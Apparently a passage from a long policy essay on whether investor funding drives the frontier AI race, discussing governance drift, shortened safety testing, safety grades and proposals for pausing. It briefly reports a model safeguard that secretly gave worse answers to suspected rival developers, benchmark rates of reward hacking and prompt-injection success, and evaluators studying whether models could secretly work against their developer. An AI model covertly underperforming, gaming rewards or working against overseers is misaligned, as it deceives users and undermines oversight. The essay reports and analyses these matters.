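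SSI also can't fund itself, so it has to return to investors when its money runs low. Without sales figures to judge it by, they would find it especially hard to tell a cautious year from a failed one. Patient investors could reduce the problem, and Sutskever may find them more easily than anyone else could. Nvidia's reported $5 billion would be more than SSI had raised in all its earlier rounds combined.

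Sutskever has since become less attached to the original plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it was. By August 2026 an investor expected SSI's first model within days. A sceptic would say the lab needs to show results for the money it has raised, but there is also a credible safety argument for gradual release, since a lab can't learn how a system behaves in the world without releasing it.

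### Drift from mission to profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of how a company can lose its principles while most of its owners still hold them. They call this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), where they apply the theory to takeovers.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it doesn't, and its shareholders care enough about the pollution that they would vote against it. A bidder who intends to pollute offers $105 a share. Someone with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling and knows that such a small holding almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so they might as well sell. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder gets the company.

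A bidder can't take over Anthropic while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, nevertheless applied the theory of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic and doubted that their unusual structures would be enough to resist pressure for profit. Drift can happen without a takeover because an engineer who thinks a test is too short, or an investor who would accept the company moving more slowly, also knows that one person's choice rarely changes the outcome. Each can accept a little less caution while wishing the company were more cautious.

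OpenAI's abandonment of its cap on investors' returns fits the theory well, because investors had asked for it and had made money conditional on it. The record at Anthropic is more mixed:

| What changed | Why it might be drift | Why it might be a changed view of risks or rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic went from holding Claude back to competing for the lead, 2022 to 2024 | It needed sales and investors | ChatGPT had already started a commercial race |
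| It relaxed requirements shortly before they applied, March and May 2025 | Meeting them could have delayed new models | Staff had learned which threats mattered |
| It applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof of danger, May 2025 | Hard to explain as drift | It could no longer rule the risk out |
| It dropped the promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Keeping the promise might have meant stopping for years | Rivals and governments hadn't followed its example |
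| It delayed Mythos and paused training, 2026 | Hard to explain as drift, though it could afford both | It had found specific dangers |

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that each time Anthropic weakened the policy, its valuation was higher. This is true but not very informative, because Anthropic's valuation rose throughout the period and its stronger safeguards also arrived at higher valuations. The order of events is better evidence. Anthropic tended to relax promises about the future as the date for keeping them approached, but it often responded to immediate dangers by spending money or giving up time. Drift explains the relaxed promises better than it explains the responses to immediate dangers.

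The essay also suggests looking for drift away from caution in decisions that are hard to see from outside the lab. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, customers and the press noticed, and the company gained a reputation for being trustworthy. But outsiders can't easily tell when a lab trains a model with less testing, so nobody rewards it for testing more.

An episode from June 2026 fits this account. Anthropic disclosed, deep in the 319-page documentation for its new model Claude Fable 5, a safeguard that would secretly give worse answers to people who appeared to be using the model to develop a competing frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and began notifying affected users, but it kept the restriction. Anthropic can argue that the restriction improves safety by slowing down less careful labs, but it also protects the company's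 lead.

Drift and a changed view of the risks are hard to separate, because the people whose views changed also own shares. Someone with a fortune in Anthropic stock may sincerely come to believe that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. That belief may be correct, but their financial stake makes it hard for them to judge it impartially.

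## Whether investment causes the race or only pays for it

Anthropic's record is not enough to determine whether investment changed the company's judgement. Companies that pay for AI in other ways are a better test. If a company that doesn't need investors races just as hard as one that does, something other than investment is probably causing the race.

People who say that investment causes the race may mean any of four things, and each predicts something different:

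| Claim | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Investment started the race | No serious rivalry before investors arrived, and little racing by companies that don't need them |
| Investment made the race faster | Labs train bigger models, or release them sooner, than they could have without the money |
| Investment makes the race harder to leave | Labs that depend on investors slow down less readily than labs that don't |
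| Investment only supplied the money | The same people race whoever pays, and investors don't change their decisions |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Investors can speed up the race by funding it without changing a founder's aims. But if investment also makes the race harder to leave, it is part of the reason labs keep racing.

### Rivalry before the large valuations

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. (The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, which their launch announcement described as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

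OpenAI had no shares or valuation when it was founded, so its founders' wish to get ahead of Google can't have come from investors. The founders' reasoning is closer to the theoretical models in which a prize alone is enough to make teams compete.

People can start a rival lab without taking extra risks to win, though. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022, according to CNBC, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because its reputation was at stake.

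OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier, and Google's caution didn't last. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and then that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that Google's AI governance lead had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. She replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

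Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022 and didn't need to raise money for AI, but it feared losing its search business to a rival. Its behaviour is strong evidence that a company can loosen its precautions without needing new investors. It is weaker evidence that shareholders don't matter, since any manager would notice a $100 billion fall in market value.

Investors also helped pay for ChatGPT, whose release alarmed Google. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and more afterwards, and ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's computers. Investment did not start the rivalry, which began before OpenAI had any outside investors, but it contributed to the loosening of precautions after 2022 by funding the product that triggered it.

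### How much faster the money made it

OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit received only about $135 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected donors to give. In 2019 they created a for-profit arm so they could take money from investors such as Microsoft.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 million training a model would need about $1.1 billion to train its successor eight years later. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing quickly since about 2010, so the large valuations didn't start that growth. But without investors, only a few companies with profits on Alphabet's scale could have kept it up.

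*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, suggests that plentiful money also changes which companies exist. It compares American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004, according to how hot the venture market was at the time. Companies funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, more patents and more citations to those patents. Investors in hot markets seem to have backed riskier and more original companies, not just worse ones.

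The same pattern could also arise because good ideas attract money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore also looked at periods when venture funds had more money because institutions were putting more into buyout funds, which buy established companies. The same institutions invest in both kinds of fund, but the popularity of buyouts has little to do with the quality of start-up ideas. The results were similar.

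Their explanation is that easy funding makes more ideas worth testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing an idea costs $1 million and the idea has a one-in-ten chance of working. If it works, the company needs another $20 million to build something worth $60 million. If the company is certain to get the $20 million, the test is worth $4 million on average, well above its cost. If the company has only a one-in-five chance of getting it, the test is worth $800,000, so nobody should pay $1 million for it.

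This fits Safe Superintelligence well, which raised billions of dollars without a product. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they now spend more in a week than a typical start-up in the study would have raised in its lifetime. The study also measured patents and bankruptcies, not speed or safety. It supports the narrower point that a hot market adds competitors, some of which wouldn't have entered a cold one.

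DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, shows that a company can stay close to the leaders with much less money. For years it relied on funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It had no outside investors when it released V4 in April 2026, a model that DeepSeek itself put three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A follower can use methods that others have already paid to discover, so DeepSeek's spending is weak evidence of what it costs to be first. This suggests that investment matters more for taking the lead than for staying close behind.

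The best-supported of the four claims is that investment made the race faster. Nobody can say by how much, because we can't observe what would have happened after 2019 without Microsoft's money. Google would have continued in any case, perhaps more slowly.

### Shortened safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3 model, and people involved said the tests had become less thorough, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI said it still put safety first and pointed to automated tools and to tests on "near final" versions of its models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

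OpenAI's reply answers part of the complaint. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, and o3 may have needed less than six months of testing because OpenAI had already studied earlier models in the same line. But a tester with only a few days has little time to follow up on a worrying result, and tests on a near-final version can miss the effects of changes made before release.

According to the report, OpenAI felt pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The main funding condition it faced at the time concerned its corporate structure, not a release date. Investors might still have added to the pressure by expecting OpenAI to stay ahead, and the report can't be used to separate their influence from that of competitors.

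A year later, a similar doubt arose over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got around all of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and in its own tests the final version blocked every confirmed serious attack. But Transformer reported that the institute couldn't properly check that version before OpenAI released the model. The safeguards may have been sound, but nothing published shows whether OpenAI went ahead without independent confirmation in order to save time.

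Some risks also arise before a model is released. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after "some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

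By late November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, and some wanted all training of new models to stop. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two labs. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

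These employees link money to safety more directly than OpenAI's testers did in 2025. But they were describing a fear about later decisions, and Anthropic had recently done the opposite of what they feared. It delayed the first stage of training for a model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. This may be the same pause the company disclosed in its S-1.

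### Whether labs that need investors behave worse

The AI Safety Index lets us compare companies with different funding sources. In June 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and a survey that five companies answered. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The funding column below is a rough classification for the period the grades cover.

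| Company | Main source of money | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's other businesses | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Its own advertising | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Outside investors; listed in Hong Kong | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's other businesses | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Outside investors, then SpaceX | 0.65 | F |
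| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Outside investors | 0.33 | F |

The five companies that relied on outside investors average 1.36, and the other four average 1.17. With only nine companies, that difference isn't meaningful. Anthropic and Mistral both rely on outside investors, and the gap between them is about 12 times as large.

People who were worried about AI founded Anthropic, so it might have scored even higher if a patient donor had funded it. Rich companies can also pay for more testing and better documentation. The scores therefore don't show that investors make labs safer or that they have no effect. To learn what investment does, we would need to know how the same lab behaves with and without it.

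The grades measure documented practice, not safety itself. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it, and acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Two indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute by answering its survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Mistral, which didn't answer the survey, said the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

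Changes in the grades over time don't help much either. Between the winter and summer editions, OpenAI raised $122 billion and fell from C+ to C. Anthropic raised $95 billion and stayed at C+. DeepSeek fell from D to F before it had completed its first outside funding round. The summer edition also added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one new reviewer joined the panel, so part of any change may come from differences in the grading.

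Tests of the models themselves give yet another ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that tests models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. But when attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with only 2.3% of attacks succeeding.

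Customers want models that finish the job and ignore hidden instructions, so a lab under commercial pressure has good reason to improve its scores on both. These scores are weak evidence of whether the lab would delay a model over a rarer and worse danger. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, a possible conflict of interest when those evaluations rank OpenAI first.

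According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Two depend on outside investors and two have large profits from other businesses, but all four face the same rivals, and some cited competitors' behaviour in their new conditions. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, blamed a capabilities race that had become "more extreme".

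Google and Meta retreated from these pledges, which suggests that competition alone is enough to cause a retreat. If dependence on investors were the main reason, they would probably have held out longer. But both are listed companies, so their retreat doesn't show what a lab with no shareholders would have done.

### Whether investment makes it harder to leave

The known training pauses in 2026 were at OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors, while Meta delayed a release and Google announced nothing comparable. This is weak evidence against the claim that investment traps labs in the race. But OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to stop after the Hugging Face attack, Google could pause without announcing it, and all the known pauses were short.

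Some labs have left the race, mostly because they didn't have enough money. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later its leaders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Character.AI, a chatbot company, made a similar deal with Google in August 2024. A lab that depends on investors has to leave when they stop funding it, so plentiful investment keeps labs in the race that would otherwise drop out.

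Leaving the race by choice, while still successful, would be financially harder for OpenAI than for Meta. If Meta stopped building frontier models, it would still have its advertising business. OpenAI would have an ageing product, staff whose shares were losing value, and contracts for computing power it no longer needed. Google is somewhere in between, since it hasn't promised investors any particular AI model but could lose its search business to a competitor's model.

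In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein found that a stock market listing has a more complicated effect than simply raising the pressure further. He compared American companies that went public after filing to list between 1985 and 2003 with those that withdrew their filings and stayed private.

Better companies may be more likely to complete a listing, so simply comparing companies that listed with those that withdrew would mislead. Bernstein instead used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. If two similar companies file six months apart, the market might rise after the first filing, leading that company to list, and fall after the second, leading that company to withdraw. Neither movement was related to the quality of their research, so later differences between such companies probably come from the listing.

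After going public, companies produced about as many patents as before, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less than they would have if the companies had stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained did less original work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more outside technology.

If Anthropic followed this pattern, going public would make its research less ambitious, which might slow progress at the frontier. It could also push the company to release ordinary products quickly. The effect may be smaller than Bernstein found, because the decline was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes. Citations to patents from the 1990s are also weak evidence of how a trillion-dollar AI lab would behave.

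The claim that investment makes the race harder to leave is plausible but unproven. Most of the support for it comes from contracts and shareholdings, which make a long pause expensive. No lab in OpenAI's or Anthropic's position has tried one, and companies funded in other ways show no clear difference in behaviour.

### People who would race anyway

Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can pay for AI out of advertising profits. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being too slow was the greater risk. The following month Meta reported higher spending plans along with a large tax charge, and its shares fell by 11% in a day. The fall suggests that shareholders were not pushing Zuckerberg to race, and he seems to accept the winner-take-all premise for his own reasons.

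Liang Wenfeng has gone further to keep investors out of his decisions. He owned nearly 90% of DeepSeek until 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. About $3 billion of that came from Liang, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Outsiders therefore put in about $4.4 billion for less than 9% of the company.

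Most of the investors didn't receive ordinary shares. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) reports that they had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, accept having no voting rights and stay invested for five years. Reuters couldn't independently verify these terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

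Before the round, Liang told investors that he put AGI research ahead of short-term profit, and some of them pressed him to find more ways to charge users. In this case the drive for AGI came from the founder, which is nearly the opposite of impatient shareholders pushing a careful lab into a race.

DeepSeek still needed the money because it plans to expand its computing capacity. American export controls limit which chips it can buy, and Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* quotes an analyst who saw no reason for Chinese labs to match American computing budgets while they can't buy the hardware. By October DeepSeek was reportedly nearing a $12 billion round, Nairametrics noted. If it now starts to release models faster or test them less, that would be some of the best evidence of how outside money affects a lab that had managed without it. The comparison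 would be rough, since its chip supply may change at the same time.

Governments also press for speed, though they have little or no money in the labs. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump strongly opposes slowing frontier development and any binding regulation. Trump holds this position despite polling, cited by Wiblin, in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. China's state AI fund does own part of DeepSeek, but Beijing's power over the lab comes from its laws rather than from that investment, which is about $150 million, or roughly 0.3% of the company's value.

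The same governments sometimes stop a lab. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The administration lifted its restrictions on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A government that wants its country to win may still hold back a model it considers dangerous, whereas no shareholder is known to have done so.

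Political pressure and investment partly overlap. In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Investors can spend money to prevent laws that would slow a lab down, even if they never tell the lab to hurry.

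Investment mostly didn't give the labs' leaders their motive to race, but it did more than pay for the race. Altman wanted to get ahead of Google before he had investors, Zuckerberg doesn't need any, and Liang took investors' money while denying most of them a vote. However, the money also brought in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out or dropped out, and it paid for the product that led Google to loosen its precautions. Some of it now pays for campaigns against the rules that might slow everyone down.

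## Arrangements that could make a pause cheaper

If the way labs raise and spend money helps keep them racing, different contracts or rules might make it easier for one of them to pause. They could reduce the reward for winning, limit how far a lab falls behind its rivals when it slows down, or lower its expenses during a pause. As of December 2026, most of these arrangements were still proposals.

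| Arrangement | What it would change | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | The prize | OpenAI had one from 2019 to 2025 |
| Windfall clause | The prize | Proposal |
| Promise to stop and help a rival | Ground lost to that rival | In OpenAI's 2018 charter; no known use |
| Outside evaluators inside labs | Ground lost, if rivals can rely on their findings | Working at Anthropic; OpenAI signed pilot agreements in November |
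| White House accord | Safety checks, but not speed | Signed, voluntary |
| Legal speed limit for every lab | Ground lost to rivals | Proposal; Anthropic has adopted a shorter limit for itself |
| Pause clauses in contracts | Bills and deadlines | No published example |
| Cash set aside for a pause | Bills | No lab has announced one |
| Liability and insurance | The cost of carrying on | Ordinary liability exists; compulsory cover for AI disasters is a proposal |

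### Shrinking the prize

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and assigned everything above that to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would not affect a $600 million share of the profits, but it would send $4 billion of a $5 billion share to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

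In the earlier worked example, the size of the prize mattered only if the lab also had another business to protect. Suppose the other business is worth $1 trillion, and a cap limits the lab's shareholders to $1.5 trillion in total. Winning then adds only $500 billion to what they would have anyway. A month's pause breaks even if it cuts the chance of disaster by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 without the cap.

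On this reasoning, the cap was of little use in 2019, when OpenAI sold almost nothing, and would have been far more useful in 2026. But investors would also have been much less willing to accept it by then. Someone who buys into OpenAI at $1.25 trillion with a cap at $1.5 trillion can gain at most 20% and can still lose everything. A cap low enough to slow a race would probably also drive investors to a rival without one.

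OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in the 2025 restructuring, mainly because new investors wanted ordinary shares. Altman gave a different reason in a letter to staff that May. He wrote that the cap made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies, which amounts to rejecting the winner-take-all premise. But if competition spreads the profits widely, few investors would ever reach a high cap, and keeping it would cost them little. Their eagerness to remove it suggests that some still thought an enormous prize was possible, though later investors had lower caps and ordinary shares are also simpler to list. The OpenAI Foundation kept a claim on very large gains through a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

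*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that labs across the industry promise, before anyone knows who will win, to donate part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. If the clause took half of a lab's annual profit above 1% of world output (about $1.1 trillion), a lab that earned $3.1 trillion in a year would donate $1 trillion. No lab is close to that threshold, so signing would cost almost nothing today.

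The clause slows the race only if the losers value the donations. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if the winner gives away half its prize and the losing team values that money half as much as its own, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams that each know only their own capability, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 56%. The clause doesn't change the incentives of shareholders who care only about their own returns, because they still get nothing if their lab loses.

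The model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives more reason to think labs would sign. In it, firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. The clause's weak point is enforcement, because a company earning several per cent of world output could afford to fight any court order for years, or move its profits somewhere the clause doesn't apply.

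### Helping a rival instead of racing it

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger was the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

By late 2026 somebody could argue that Anthropic was close to qualifying. Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance that an AI system could create its own successor by the end of 2028, although that isn't quite OpenAI's definition of AGI. But OpenAI was aiming to automate its own research by March 2028, so it could reply that Anthropic wouldn't get there first. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough.

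The promise has the most effect when a lab has fallen clearly behind but still has the money to continue. In a closer race, each lab can reasonably believe it will win, so neither has to stop, and a lab that is years behind might have given up anyway. For OpenAI, stopping while it could still compete would be very expensive. It would still owe its suppliers for computing, and its investors would own shares in a company that had agreed to stop competing. The winner could compensate them with some of its own shares, but that would resemble a merger and would need to satisfy competition authorities.

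The charter's promise came closest to a test in November 2023. After dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports, and Amodei declined. The directors were looking for a chief executive and are not known to have invoked the charter. The promise has no fixed trigger and no outside judge, and would be more credible with both.

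### Slowing down together

In July 2026 employees of several labs published a letter about pacing AI development. They couldn't commit their employers to anything, but Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask labs to stop training. His plan has three steps:

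1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

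Altman promised to match the first step of Amodei's plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would leave most of the race in place, because a lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each endorsed a variation of the plan. Amodei had asked for a waiver from competition law so that labs could discuss joint limits.

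On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its models.

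### What the evaluators can see

METR put six people inside Anthropic in October 2026. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

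Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does a narrower review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the access Altman promised.

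As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The labs have reason to worry about trade secrets, such as details of how they train their models, since an evaluator may later work at a rival. But evaluators often need those details to judge the danger.

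Evaluators also depend on someone for money. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic.

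Six people also can't read everything a company with 5,300 employees produces. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called the arrangement a pilot and said Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. Evaluators can make a slowdown easier for rivals to believe, but nothing in the published terms at either lab lets them stop a training run.

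### A rule for every lab

In the earlier worked example, a month's pause costs shareholders $90 billion if a rival gains ground and $18 billion if none does. A rule that binds every lab keeps each lab's loss close to the smaller figure. It also spares managers from having to explain to investors why they paused when a competitor didn't.

But each lab would gain by breaking the rule while the others obeyed it. If a month's lead is worth $90 billion, each day of secret training is worth about $3 billion. The European Union's AI Act generally caps fines for breaking its rules on general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's autumn 2026 sales, the largest fine would have been about $2 billion, less than the gain from one day of secret training. Fines of that size wouldn't deter a lab that believed a lead was worth that much, even if it were certain to be caught. Inspectors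 would have to detect a breach within days, and a government would need the power to stop the training run.

Large training runs are hard to hide from the owner of a data centre, because they occupy many thousands of chips for weeks. But a lab might claim that its chips were serving customers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, the lab would keep records of its training, and inspectors would compare the two. Nobody has used such a system at the scale of a frontier lab. It would also miss some progress, since researchers can discover better training methods through small experiments.

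On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing with audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new model to help build its successors. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter relaying a Reuters report.

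If a lab finishes a frontier model every three months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the time between models. It would slow the lab only a little, since the lab could still do research with the previous model during the wait. A 90-day wait would slow it significantly, because the wait would last nearly the whole interval and the AI doing the lab's research would always be one generation behind.

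Anthropic also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, Parekh notes. The shares had already been recovering from a low on 25 November, so the rise may have had other causes, but there is no sign that the delay frightened investors.

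#### Rivals abroad and new competitors

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. If models that anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones, a six-week delay would use up roughly a third of the lead. A year's delay would use up all of it if the followers kept their pace, but they might slow down, because they move faster when they can copy methods the leader has already found. Amodei combines pacing with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which he hopes will preserve the lead. Those limits also make his third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

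Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks America's lead is large enough to weaken this objection, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

The main domestic complaint is that regulation would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative argues that only rich companies could meet the new requirements and that the result would be an AI cartel. The objection is strong for rules with high fixed costs. Six resident evaluators would be a burden for a company of 50 people but a minor expense for Anthropic. Lawmakers could exempt any company that spends less than a set amount on training.

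Unlike paperwork, a limit on the pace of frontier development holds back the leaders most and gives followers time to catch up. It could still help the leaders make money. Better models have forced labs to cut prices every few months. If labs released fewer new models, existing ones would stay profitable for longer, so the limit might appeal even to investors with no interest in safety.

### Paying the bills during a pause

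Labs would still owe rent on their computing power during a joint slowdown. A computing contract could let a lab suspend its payments during a safety pause, but no published contract does. Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice comes closest, but by leaving it would lose access to the machines.

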